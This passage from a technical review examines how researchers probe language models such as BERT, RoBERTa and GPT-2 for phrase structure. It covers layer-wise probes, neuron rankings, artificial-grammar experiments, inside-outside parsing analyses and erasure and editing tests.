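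*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same pipeline in a Dutch model and in mBERT. Information about parts of speech was more spread out across layers than the peak suggested. The most informative layers were also consistently earlier in mBERT than in the monolingual models. This may help explain why frozen mBERT did so much worse than the English BERT on whole English trees, since both probes used only the last layer.

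### Short phrases before whole clauses

The best layer also depends on the size of the structure. According to Tenney and colleagues, Peters and colleagues observed in 2018 that the lower layers of a language model encode more local syntax and the higher layers more complex meaning. In the recurrent networks that Blevins and colleagues probed, deeper layers were generally better for predicting labels higher in the tree. Jawahar and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's lower layers capture phrase-level information. These findings are consistent with a middle-layer peak for LCA prediction, since the smallest constituent shared by many word pairs is a whole clause.

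*Derivational Probing* tests the effect of phrase size more directly in BERT-base and BERT-large. It applies cumulative scoring to probes for distances in the dependency tree, using 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. It scores the links inside small phrases separately from the links that form the skeleton of the clause. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small phrases are "The concert" and "a major stir", and the skeleton links "caused" to "concert" and "stir". In both models and every type of sentence tested, the skeleton had a higher expected layer than subject, object and prepositional phrases.

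This is consistent with BERT assembling phrases first and then joining them into a clause. However, links within a phrase also tend to be shorter than links to the main verb, and dependency probes do better on neighbouring words. Some of the difference may reflect the distance between words instead of their level in the tree. Comparing links of equal length would help separate the two.

The same experiment shows that the probing method can change how accuracy varies across layers. The accuracy of earlier dependency probes on single layers peaked in the middle and then declined. In *Derivational Probing*, accuracy levelled off around the middle layers, probably because each probe could use a weighted average of all the layers up to its own, including earlier layers that were easier to read.

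### Profiles of left-to-right models

Recent work on left-to-right models tells us less about constituents, because the studies described here measure other kinds of syntax.

Diego-Simón and colleagues used layer 16 for their dependency probes because earlier work had found it best for dependency structure. That is halfway up the 32 layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and two thirds of the way up BERT-large. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) probes each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 3,000 Penn Treebank trees converted to dependency trees. Adding syntactic information to the models improved the probes' scores mainly in the lower and upper layers. This would make sense if the middle layers already encoded most of what the probes could read.

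*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* comes closest to constituency with its contrasts between embedded clauses, although its probes learn distances in dependency trees. One test measures the distance between "what" and the embedded subject in questions like these:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In each of the 13 models, the "expect" question differs most from the "see" question at one layer, and the "think" question differs most from it at another. Naming a single "syntax layer" would have been misleading even for two contrasts this similar. The study calls it opportunistic to report only the peak, and instead gives the share of layers that show each effect. For the "think" question, that share was lowest in Gemma-3-1B, at 63%, and was at least 97% in five models.

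Accuracy doesn't always drop in the late layers, either. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to identify who would leave in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Accuracy stayed high through the final layers. The benchmark has only 48 items, so one item changes the accuracy by two percentage points, and small differences between layers mean little.

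In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Their similarity score compares two sets, each containing one sentence from every pair, and measures whether sentences that lie close together in one set have partners that lie close together in the other. It is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

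When the vectors of each sentence's last six tokens were concatenated, the score for syntax in this sense was above 0.7 in every layer, with no clear peak. The score for meaning, measured on pairs of paraphrases, was low in the early layers and peaked in the central ones.

However, different trees can have the same sequence of parts of speech. Both readings of "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" do, so the measure can't distinguish them. The high score in early layers is also not very surprising, because a word alone usually determines its part of speech. In Tenney and colleagues' data, a probe on BERT's input vectors got 89% of part-of-speech tags right.

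Layer profiles also don't show which word's vector holds the information. A left-to-right model has no evidence that the subject "The old dog" has ended until it processes "chased", so a probe on the vector for "dog" could fail at every layer even if the model encodes the boundary in the vector for "chased".

### Ranking individual neurons

Within a layer, the information could sit in a few neurons or be spread over many. RoBERTa has 9,984 neurons in all, and a linear probe gives each one a weight per label. Arps and colleagues used these weights to rank the neurons, following a method by Dalvi and colleagues from 2019. They trained the probe to minimise

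L(θ) = −Σ_j log P_θ(t_j | s_j) + λ1 ‖θ‖_1 + λ2 ‖θ‖_2²

The first term is the usual training loss, where t_j is the correct label for example s_j and θ is the probe's weights. The other two terms form the elastic-net penalty, where ‖θ‖_1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖θ‖_2² is the sum of their squares. Arps and colleagues set both λ1 and λ2 to 0.001.

The absolute-value penalty is mainly responsible for pushing small weights to zero, because a useless weight of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum of absolute values but only 0.0001 to the sum of squares. The squared penalty favors spreading weight across similar neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. Weights of 2 and 0 have the same sum of absolute values as weights of 1 and 1, but their squares add up to 4 instead of 2.

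After training, neurons with larger weights rank higher. To test the ranking, Arps and colleagues trained new chunking probes on only the top-ranked neurons, only the bottom-ranked ones or a random selection. The choice made very little difference to accuracy. Probes using 20 to 30% of RoBERTa's neurons were as accurate as probes using all of them, on both simple and detailed tags.

Arps and colleagues conclude that syntactic information is widely distributed, and the result supports them. But 20 to 30% of the neurons is 2,000 to 3,000, as many as in three or four layers. A random fifth of the network includes about 150 neurons from every layer. Since each layer passes much of its content to the next, such a sample probably contains several versions of the same information.

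Because of this redundancy, an informative neuron can also rank low. If ten neurons carry the same signal, the squared penalty divides the weight among them, and each may rank below a less useful neuron that has no duplicates. Weights also depend on the scale of a neuron's values, because a neuron with large values needs only a small weight to have the same effect.

The ranking worked even less well for LCA prediction, where randomly chosen neurons sometimes did better than the top-ranked ones. Arps and colleagues point to the input, which contains every neuron twice, once for each word, so a selection can include a neuron for the left word but not for the right.

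Arps and colleagues looked at which layers the top-ranked neurons for each category came from. For S, most were in the middle layers, which agrees with the layer-by-layer results. Position neurons in the input layer also helped with S, because the classifier could use distance as a shortcut. Neurons in the highest layers mattered less for S than for NP, and they suggest that this is because noun phrases vary more in structure.

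### Whether syntax and meaning use different neurons

Arps and colleagues also claim that different sets of neurons capture syntactic and semantic information. They ranked the neurons for simple chunking three times, using probes trained on the original text and on its two nonsense versions, with a third and two thirds of the words replaced. They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons each pair of rankings shared. The last column gives the overlap that two random rankings would have:

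| Top neurons compared | Original and one third replaced | Original and two thirds replaced | One third and two thirds replaced | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 1% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 26.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 35.7% | 29.6% | 34.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 50% |

The overlap between the top-ranked neurons is above chance in every row, although Arps and colleagues describe it as relatively small and presume that a probe trained on nonsense relies more on syntax and less on meaning. Of the roughly 1,000 neurons in the top 10%, the rankings from the original and the most heavily altered text share about 207, twice as many as expected by chance. In the top 1%, they share 16 times as many as expected by chance.

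The low overlap is weak evidence for separate neurons, because a probe reaches the same chunking accuracy with almost any 20 to 30% of the neurons. Small changes in the training data could therefore reorder the ranking even if the probe kept using the same kind of information.

The overlap between the two altered versions also suggests that nonsense doesn't move the probe from "meaning neurons" to "syntax neurons". If it did, the two rankings from altered text should resemble each other more than either resembles the ranking from the original. In the top 10% of neurons, they share 26.6%, barely more than the 25.4% that the original shares with the lightly altered text. In the top 1%, they have the lowest overlap of the three pairs.

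The table lacks a baseline for the overlap between two probes trained on different samples of the original text. If that overlap were also around 25%, the table would show only that the rankings are unstable, whereas an overlap of 80% would make the claim much stronger. The published overlap figures probably come from the preprint's smaller experiments, because they are identical in both versions even though the chunking scores and the amount of training data changed.

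Syntax and meaning could also be separate without using different neurons. For example, a model could store a syntactic feature as the sum of two neurons' activations and a semantic feature as their difference. Both features use both neurons, but each can change without affecting the other. They lie in different directions in vector space, so a ranking of single neurons would miss the separation.

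Acevedo and colleagues tested directions in DeepSeek-V3. For each sentence vector X, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a syntactic direction S. They then removed the part of X that lies along S:

X − (X · S / |S|²) S

If X is (3, 4) and S is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). For meaning, they averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages and removed that direction in the same way. They tested the results in two ways. A linear classifier had to identify the sequence of parts of speech, and a search had to place the sentence's paraphrase among the three closest matches. The success rates at the best layer, in percent, were:

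| Direction removed | Parts of speech | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
| Syntax | 10 | 90 |

The fall to 10% is about what one would expect, because the removed direction is nearly the average that a linear classifier would use to recognise the sequence. Removing meaning left the syntactic score unchanged, which is more informative. This result is better evidence for partial separation than the overlap of neuron rankings, although it concerns sequences of parts of speech rather than phrases.

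The evidence that meaning can be separated from syntax is less clear. Removing syntax made the paraphrase search slightly more successful, but it made paraphrases considerably less alike on the neighbour-based similarity score. Acevedo and colleagues conclude from the similarity scores that syntax is easier to isolate from meaning than the reverse. They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as a noun's position relative to the verb.

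## Models trained on artificial grammars

Nonce sentences remove most sensible word combinations, but some of the sentences are ungrammatical, and their trees still follow the PTB's conventions. To avoid these problems, some researchers train a model from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar. They know the tree behind every string because the grammar produced both. The symbols have no meaning that could help a probe, and the researchers can control how ambiguous the strings are.

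### How a grammar produces strings

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a sequence of symbols, whatever stands next to it. These three rules form a very small one:

- S → A B
- A → x y
- B → x y x

The rules replace S with A B, then A with "x y" and B with "x y x", which gives the string "x y x y x". No rule replaces x or y, so the string is finished, and its tree is [S [A x y] [B x y x]]. If every rule has a probability, the grammar is a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) and can generate random text.

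A fourth rule, S → B A, adds the string "x y x x y" and creates local ambiguity. Both strings begin with "x y x", which could be a complete B or an A followed by the first symbol of a B, and the fourth symbol is needed to tell which. A designer can make such ambiguity more or less common by changing how many of the possible sequences have a rule.

### GPT-2 on seven-level grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025, first released in 2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used grammars with seven levels. The top level is the start symbol, the bottom level has three visible symbols, and each level in between has three categories of its own. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols. In the hardest of the five main grammars, each category has three or four rules and the median string has 247 symbols.

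The main model was GPT-2 small, a left-to-right model with 12 layers and, in this version, 86 million parameters. It was trained only to predict the next symbol, on 4.9 billion symbols of text with no trees marked. The grammars can produce so many strings that a test string would almost never have appeared in training.

Allen-Zhu and Li then probed for two things at every level of the tree: the category above each symbol, and whether the symbol is the last one in its constituent. For "x y x y x", the labels at the level of A and B are:

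| | x | y | x | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Category** | A | A | B | B | B |
| **Ends a constituent** | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Predicting the category resembles LCA prediction, except that a fixed level, rather than a second word, determines the constituent. Predicting the ends resembles finding the E and S tags in chunking, but for constituents of every size. The labels for all levels together determine the whole tree.

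The probe combines vectors from the entire string:

G_i = Σ_r Σ_k w_{r,i→k} f_r(E_k)

w_{r,i→k} = exp(P_{i,r} · P_{k,r}) / Σ_m exp(P_{i,r} · P_{m,r})

Here E_k is the last-layer vector at position k, each f_r is one of 16 linear maps, or "heads", and the P are learned position vectors. The weights w depend only on the positions i and k, so the probe is still linear in the model's vectors. The probe needs the whole string because a symbol's category can depend on later symbols, which a left-to-right model hasn't processed yet.

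The accuracies for categories in the hardest grammar, in percent, were:

| Level | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative positions | DeBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the symbols) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2 (just below the start symbol) | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

In the easiest grammar, GPT-2 reached 100% at every level. The second column is for a version whose attention uses the distance between symbols, as in many newer models. The random network scores much lower with the same probe. Its scores rise again near the top of the tree, probably because the start symbol has few rules, so the category above a symbol is easier to predict from the symbol's position.

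For constituent ends, GPT-2's accuracy was at least 98.3% at every level, but high accuracy is easy to reach when constituents are long. A level-2 constituent has about 100 symbols, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 99% of the time. At that level, the random network scored 99.4% and GPT-2 99.7%. The level-5 result is more informative because constituents there have only about six symbols, so always answering "no" would be right about 84% of the time. The random network scored 85.6% at level 5 and GPT-2 98.3%.

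### Where the information is stored

Allen-Zhu and Li also restricted the probe to the vector at the symbol itself, or to that vector and its two neighbours. Applied to the GPT models at the last symbol of a constituent, these probes accurately predicted the constituent's category. They could also predict whether a constituent ended at a given symbol. The end is a natural place for a left-to-right model to store this information, because the model has not read the whole constituent until then.

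This is relevant to the English results, in which GPT did worse than BERT at predicting a word's ancestors. The probes in those experiments received the word's own vector, wherever the word stood in its phrase. If English models also store a phrase's category at its last word, probing only last words would be a fairer test of left-to-right models.

DeBERTa, a later BERT-style model, did worse than either version of GPT-2 at levels 2 and 3, and its vectors at the ends of constituents didn't contain the higher categories. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is because a masked model can fill in a missing symbol from perhaps 20 symbols around it, without information about the top of the tree. This is plausible, but they tested only one masked model and trained each model once per grammar. DeBERTa was also slightly better than GPT-2 at levels 4 and 5, so its weakness was with constituents of 40 symbols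 or more, which are longer than most English sentences.

### Parsing by dynamic programming

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by solving smaller ones, storing the answers and reusing them. To parse "x y x y x" in this way with the four rules:

1. Find the short constituents. An A could cover symbols 1–2 or 3–4, and a B could cover 1–3 or 3–5.
2. Combine neighbours. S → A B works with the A on 1–2 and the B on 3–5. S → B A fails, because the symbols left over after the B on 1–3 are "y x", which is not an A.
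3. Keep what belongs to the S that covers the whole string. The A on 3–4 and the B on 1–3 drop out.

The method is efficient because a string of n symbols has only n(n + 1)/2 spans, while the number of possible trees can grow exponentially with n.

A left-to-right transformer that parsed like this would have to store "A on 1–2" somewhere, most conveniently at position 2. When it found the B at position 5, it would have to retrieve that result from position 2 to complete the S. It should therefore attend from the end of one constituent to the end of the constituent just before it.

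Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this pattern in GPT-2. Attention depended heavily on distance, so they first subtracted the average for each distance:

excess_{j→i} = a_{j→i} − average attention at distance j − i

The remaining attention was stronger at the ends of constituents. It was strongest when both positions were ends, and it was stronger for the nearest ends than for more distant ones.

They call this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, although they say that identifying the exact procedure is nearly impossible because there are exponentially many ways to carry it out. In the experiments, a probe can read the necessary partial answers from the vectors, and attention tends to go where the algorithm would need it. But nobody altered the stored categories or the attention to see whether the predictions changed, so the experiments don't show that GPT-2 combines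 the answers as the algorithm would.

One of their own variants weakens the attention evidence. Each of its heads always averages over a fixed number of preceding symbols, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of constituents. Its category scores in the hardest grammar were still 93.2% at level 3 and 93.5% at level 2, as good as those of GPT-2 with relative positions, so encoding the tree doesn't require attention to constituent ends. Such attention may help with generation, where models with fixed attention did better than the original GPT-2 but not as well as the version with relative positions.

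### Masked models and the probability of a constituent

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, asked why a masked model would learn to parse at all. Their answer relies on the inside-outside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that computes probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The inside probability α(X, i, j) is the chance that category X produces words i to j:

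α(X, i, j) = Σ_{Y,Z} Σ_k P(X → Y Z) α(Y, i, k) α(Z, k+1, j)

The outside probability β(X, i, j) is the probability that the grammar produces the rest of the sentence with an X spanning i to j. Multiplying it by the inside probability α(X, i, j) gives μ = α × β, the joint probability of the sentence and that constituent.

Suppose a grammar generates the string "x y x y x", and its rules S → A B and S → B A have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A B on symbols 1–3 has an inside probability of 1 but an outside probability of 0, because the remaining symbols, "y x", can't form an A. An A on symbols 1–2 has an inside probability of 1 and an outside probability of 0.7. Dividing the product of these two by the probability of the whole string, also 0.7, gives 1, so the string certainly has an A on symbols 1–2.

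Zhao and colleagues prove that if a PCFG generated the text, this algorithm makes the best possible predictions of hidden words. Training a masked model on such text therefore pushes its predictions toward the algorithm's. But any other procedure with the same output would predict equally well, so the proof doesn't establish that a trained model runs this algorithm.

"Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?" shows how a transformer could run the inside-outside algorithm. The first half of the layers computes inside probabilities, with each layer handling spans one word longer than the layer before, and the second half computes outside probabilities. For a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, with 1,600 categories, and a sentence of 25 words, this would take about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 heads per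 layer and vectors of 768 numbers.

An approximate version keeps only the 20 most frequent phrase categories and compresses their probabilities. It needs 15 heads and, for 25 words, vectors of 1,275 numbers. Its unlabelled F1 on the PTB is 71.3, compared with 78.8 for the exact algorithm. But it still needs about 51 layers, so a 12-layer model can't run this algorithm on sentences of ordinary length.

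To see what models actually learn, Zhao and colleagues trained RoBERTa models on text generated by the PTB grammar. The text has English words but no sensible combinations beyond what the grammar's rules impose. They then trained probes much like those of Vilares and colleagues. The unlabelled F1 scores, averaged over sentences, were:

| | Generated text | Real PTB sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inside-outside algorithm | 81.6 | 78.8 |
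| Linear probe, 12-layer model | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| Linear probe, one-layer model | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Input vectors only | below 41 | below 41 |

Even the exact algorithm doesn't reach 100 on text from its own grammar, because different trees can produce the same sentence. The 12-layer model scores within about ten points of the algorithm without any access to word meaning. A linear probe trained on generated text and tested on real sentences scored 64.3, still far above the score for the input vectors.

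A control task supports the result. With vectors from layer 9, the linear probe predicted real changes in tree depth with 80.1% accuracy and arbitrary labels for words with 59.5%. With the input vectors, it predicted the arbitrary labels more accurately (75.8%) than the changes in tree depth (60.6%).

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict the probability that a span was a constituent from the vectors of its first and last words. For a probe with a hidden layer, the correlation between the predictions and the algorithm's probabilities was 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. For a linear probe, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.51.

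They take the correlations as a sign that training on masked words encourages a model to approximate the algorithm. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because constituents of the most likely tree tend to have high probabilities and other spans tend to have low ones. A model that encoded only that tree, without probabilities, would also produce a substantial correlation. A better test would use only spans about which the algorithm is uncertain, such as those that depend on where a prepositional phrase attaches.

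### How the categories appear during training

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tracked learning in GPT-2-style models trained on grammars from an earlier study, *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026). The grammars have three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and a quarter of all possible symbol pairs and triples have a rule. The models' task was to predict the last symbol of a string from the others.

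These grammars are simple enough to calculate how well a model can do with limited knowledge. Let v be the number of symbols per level and f the share of sequences with a rule. For a model that uses only the two preceding symbols, the expected loss is approximately:

- ln(vf) if every constituent has three parts
- ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 if constituents can have two or three parts

With v = 8 and f = 1/4, these are 0.69 and 1.21. The difference of 0.52 comes from not knowing whether the last constituent has two parts or three.

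Parley trained models on strings with varying tree shapes and tested them on new strings in which every constituent had three parts. The test loss stayed near 1.21 for a while, then dropped to 0.69 and later to lower values, all of which matched the calculations. At each drop, linear probes began to detect the category that the model needed for that improvement, starting with the smaller constituents. In the trained models, probes could detect the highest category from the middle layer onwards, and predictions of the last symbol improved over the second half of the network. Parley interprets the two halves of the network as performing the inside and outside steps of the algorithm.

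When every constituent had three parts, the model did not need to work out the tree's shape, and a three-layer model learned the task perfectly and showed no such division. When the shapes varied, three layers were not enough in any of Parley's attempts, but six were. The two halves appear only when the task requires parsing, which supports the interpretation. But this evidence still comes from probes, and other procedures could also collect information first and use it later.

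Allen-Zhu and Li's models also learned small constituents first. After 2,500 training steps on what appears to be the hardest grammar, probes predicted level-5 categories with 84% accuracy, but level-2 categories no better than in the random network. By contrast, *Unraveling Syntax* (2026) reports that small transformers tended to learn the parts of a grammar in parallel instead of mastering the simpler ones first. The order may depend on the grammar. In Parley's grammars, the statistical clues get weaker at each higher level, which by itself favours learning the lower levels first.

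### How large a transformer has to be

In the construction by Zhao and colleagues, the number of layers grows with the length of the sentence. For a string of 729 symbols, it would need 1,457 layers, but GPT-2 managed with 12. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, prove that the number of layers can depend on the depth of the tree instead. They consider grammars without recursion in which every symbol lies at the same depth d and all rules for a category have the same length. For such a grammar, they construct a left-to-right transformer with:

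- d transformer blocks, each with c attention heads
- 5d + 7 further feed-forward layers, each with at most 4cBM² neurons

Here c is the number of different tree shapes, B is the largest number of parts in a rule, and M is the largest number of rules at one level. For grammars with six levels of rules, such as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, the model has six blocks and 37 feed-forward layers. The model gives almost no probability to impossible next words, but it may not give the right probabilities to the possible ones.

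However, c can be enormous, and the construction needs an attention head for each tree shape. If constituents can have two or three parts, Parley counts 1,872 shapes for three levels of rules, and the same calculation gives about 10⁸⁸ for six. Requiring all of a category's rules to have the same length excludes some shapes, but c can still grow extremely fast. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on c prevents tight bounds for the PTB. The theorem therefore explains how a network with few layers could process a deep tree, but not how GPT-2 does so with 12 heads per layer.

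Such proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that a transformer can learn them. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives an exact construction for transformers that repeat their layers and have extra blank positions.

### How far the results apply to English

The grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li differ from English in ways that matter for parsing, because each category occurs at only one level and all visible symbols are equally deep. In English, a noun phrase can contain a clause that contains another noun phrase, and one word may be directly under the top clause while another is ten levels down. Allen-Zhu and Li got similar probing results with grammars whose branches differ in depth, so the results probably don't depend on equal depth. In another test, they replaced each visible symbol with a word from a set of possible words,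 as if "noun" became "dog" or "cat". The models learned these grammars too, and their input vectors for words from the same set clustered together.

A more serious difference is that English seems to be much easier to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li built a grammar from the common rules in the Penn Treebank. It has 44 symbols and 156 rules, and it produces sequences of part-of-speech tags. After training, about 95% of the sequences generated by a two-layer model with only 135,000 parameters were grammatical, compared with 99% for a model with 1.3 million parameters. Models this small failed on the hardest artificial grammar.

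English sentences are short and contain many local clues to their structure. In the PTB grammar, for example, an adverb followed by an adjective must be part of an adjective phrase. The artificial grammars use few categories to make such clues rare, so a model has to consider long stretches of the string. A model trained on English may be able to rely on local clues most of the time, so evidence of dynamic programming in models trained on artificial grammars doesn't show that BERT or an English GPT parses that way. The result for the tiny model does suggest that BERT is large enough to learn the common rules of English phrase structure, since it has hundreds of times as many parameters.

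Zhao and colleagues' experiments are closer to English because their grammar keeps the words and the rare rules. But a PCFG leaves out much of what determines English trees, such as whether "with clams" in "eat pasta with clams" modifies "pasta" or "eat". The exact parser for their grammar gets an unlabelled F1 of 78.8 on real PTB sentences, while the linear probes of Arps and colleagues reached a labelled F1 of 82.6 with RoBERTa trained on ordinary text. The comparison is rough because the two studies score trees differently, but it suggests that RoBERTa's vectors contain information about English trees that the exact parser lacks.

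## Whether the model uses the phrase structure that classifiers find

A probe can read phrase boundaries from a model's vectors even if the model never uses them to predict a word. Arps and colleagues left open whether models use this information, because they were looking for "distributional evidence for linguistic theory". Other researchers have tested this by changing a model's vectors or by giving the model a task in which phrase structure should affect its answers.

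### How readable information can go unused

Suppose a vector has two entries, and the model's score for the word "cats" is 3 times the first entry plus 0 times the second. If the second entry is 1 at the end of every phrase and 0 elsewhere, a linear probe will find phrase ends perfectly. But changing that entry won't change the score for "cats".

Information about phrase structure can be a by-product of other information that the model uses. For example, a classifier can infer from a vector that encodes the word "the" that a noun phrase is probably beginning, whether or not the model uses that fact. The information can also be left over from an earlier layer that used it, because later layers never removed it.

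There is some evidence that a model doesn't always use the structure that a classifier can find in it. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of dependency probes didn't predict how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Chen and Chin cite this result in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*.

### Erasing phrase boundaries

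Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it. For phrase beginnings, the procedure was:

1. Run text through BERT and record the last-layer vectors.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict whether each word begins a phrase.
3. Remove the part of every vector that lies along the directions the classifier uses.
4. Train a new classifier on the remaining vectors and remove its directions too. Continue until a classifier is at most one point better than always giving the commonest answer.
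5. Predict words from the cleaned vectors and compare the accuracy with the original.

Step 3 uses the projection that Acevedo and colleagues used to remove syntax or meaning from DeepSeek-V3's vectors. Afterwards, the classifier's weighted sum of the entries in each word's vector is 0, so the classifier can no longer tell the words apart. Step 4 is necessary because other directions may carry the same information.

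Removing any direction could harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They tested BERT with the word to be predicted visible in the input and with it hidden, as in BERT's training. The percentages of words that BERT predicted correctly were:

| Label erased | Directions removed | Original | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
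| Phrase start, word visible | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Phrase end, word visible | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |
| Part of speech, word visible | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Phrase start, word hidden | 35 | 57.71 | 57.46 | 56.89 |
| Phrase end, word hidden | 52 | 57.71 | 57.27 | 56.19 |
| Part of speech, word hidden | 240 | 56.98 | 54.55 | 33.28 |

When the word to be predicted was visible in the input, erasing information about phrase boundaries slightly improved the predictions, although a probe had identified the boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries to predict words at this point in the network. But when the word is in the input, the model only has to reproduce it, which hardly requires information about phrases.

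The results with hidden words are a better test, and they show some harm from erasing phrase boundaries. BERT made about 8 fewer correct predictions per 1,000 words when phrase starts were erased and 15 fewer when phrase ends were erased, compared with roughly 3 and 4 fewer when random directions were removed. These effects are small next to that of erasing parts of speech, which lost about 240 per 1,000. But Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by these losses, because erasing each property requires removing a different number of directions.

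BERT could also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. To check, Elazar and colleagues erased information about these boundaries from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase starts hurt BERT's predictions most in layers 5 and 7, though the loss was not large, and erasing phrase ends hurt them most in layer 6. Probes also tend to detect syntax most easily in these middle layers.

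### What else erasure removes

The classifier in step 2 uses anything that helps it predict the label. Determiners often begin phrases, so erasing information about where phrases start probably also erases some of the difference between determiners and other words. BERT could then predict more words incorrectly even if it never used phrase boundaries.

Elazar and colleagues tried to control for this by adding the correct label back to each cleaned vector and retraining the word-prediction layer. With the word hidden, accuracy rose to about 61% for both phrase labels, above the original 57.7%. They take such a recovery as a sign that they removed little besides the intended property. But the label also adds new information about the hidden word. A word that begins a phrase is more likely to be "the" than one that ends it, so the label could make up for lost information that had nothing to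 do with phrases.

Removing random directions is a weak control when only a few are removed. Removing 35 random directions out of 768 has little effect, and removing almost any 35 that carry useful information would probably do more harm. A stricter control would erase an unrelated property that is encoded in about as many directions.

The method has the opposite problem with properties that take many directions to erase. To erase dependency labels when the word was hidden from the model, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the vectors have, so nothing was left. Accuracy fell to 4.67% in both the real and the random version.

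Erasure can also underestimate how much a model uses a property, because it removes only what a linear classifier can detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased a property from one layer, probes sometimes predicted it more accurately from later layers, which suggests that the network had rebuilt it from the remaining information. The small losses for phrase boundaries are therefore weak evidence both that BERT uses the boundaries and that it uses them very little.

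### Editing a partial parse

Researchers can also edit the information instead of removing it and check whether the model's predictions change to match. The editing experiments described here use left-to-right models, and none edits Penn Treebank constituents. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, edited dependency links in GPT-2.

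The experiment used ambiguous openings such as "Even though the band left the party". "The party" can be the object of "left", and then a main clause such as "I stayed" must follow. It can also be the subject of the main clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". When GPT-2 has read only as far as "party", nothing in the text shows which continuation will come.

Eisape and colleagues described the possible partial trees with a parser that keeps a stack of the pieces it has built. At each step, the parser either links the top two pieces or moves on to the next word. Linking "party" to "left" makes "party" the object, while moving on without a link leaves it free to be a subject.

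They trained three probes on the PTB to predict the parser's next step from GPT-2's vectors:

- a distance probe, which links two pieces if their main words are close together after a linear transformation
- a stack probe, which passes the vectors of those two words through a small nonlinear network
- a probe without a stack, which can draw on all the preceding words

To edit a vector h toward a parsing step a, they repeatedly applied

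h_new = h + ε ∇_h P(a | h)

P(a | h) is the probability that the probe assigns to step a given h. The gradient ∇_h points in the direction in which that probability rises fastest, and ε is a small step size. Eisape and colleagues then had GPT-2 continue from the edited vectors and measured how the probabilities of different continuations changed.

Edits based on the stack probe worked as intended at several layers of both GPT-2 small and the much larger GPT-2-XL. Editing toward the subject reading made continuations like "went on" more likely, and editing toward the object reading favoured continuations that fit that reading. The largest effect was at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where continuations that fit the subject reading became about eight times as likely on average, but Eisape and colleagues call their effects small in absolute terms. An eightfold rise could take a continuation's probability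 from 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000.

Edits based on the other two probes didn't steer the predictions as expected, even though one of them, the probe without a stack, had given the correct parsing steps the highest probability of the three. Evidently, the probe that predicts the parse best isn't always the one that finds what the model uses.

Even the successful edits may have changed more than the parse. Eisape and colleagues also measured continuations that fit both readings or neither, and the edits didn't have the predicted effects on these. An edit could also work by making the model treat "left" more like a verb that takes no object. When Eisape and colleagues replaced "left" with "performed", GPT-2's predictions shifted toward the subject reading without any of these edits. The model might therefore be using information about individual verbs, without storing a partial tree.

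### Features behind garden-path readings

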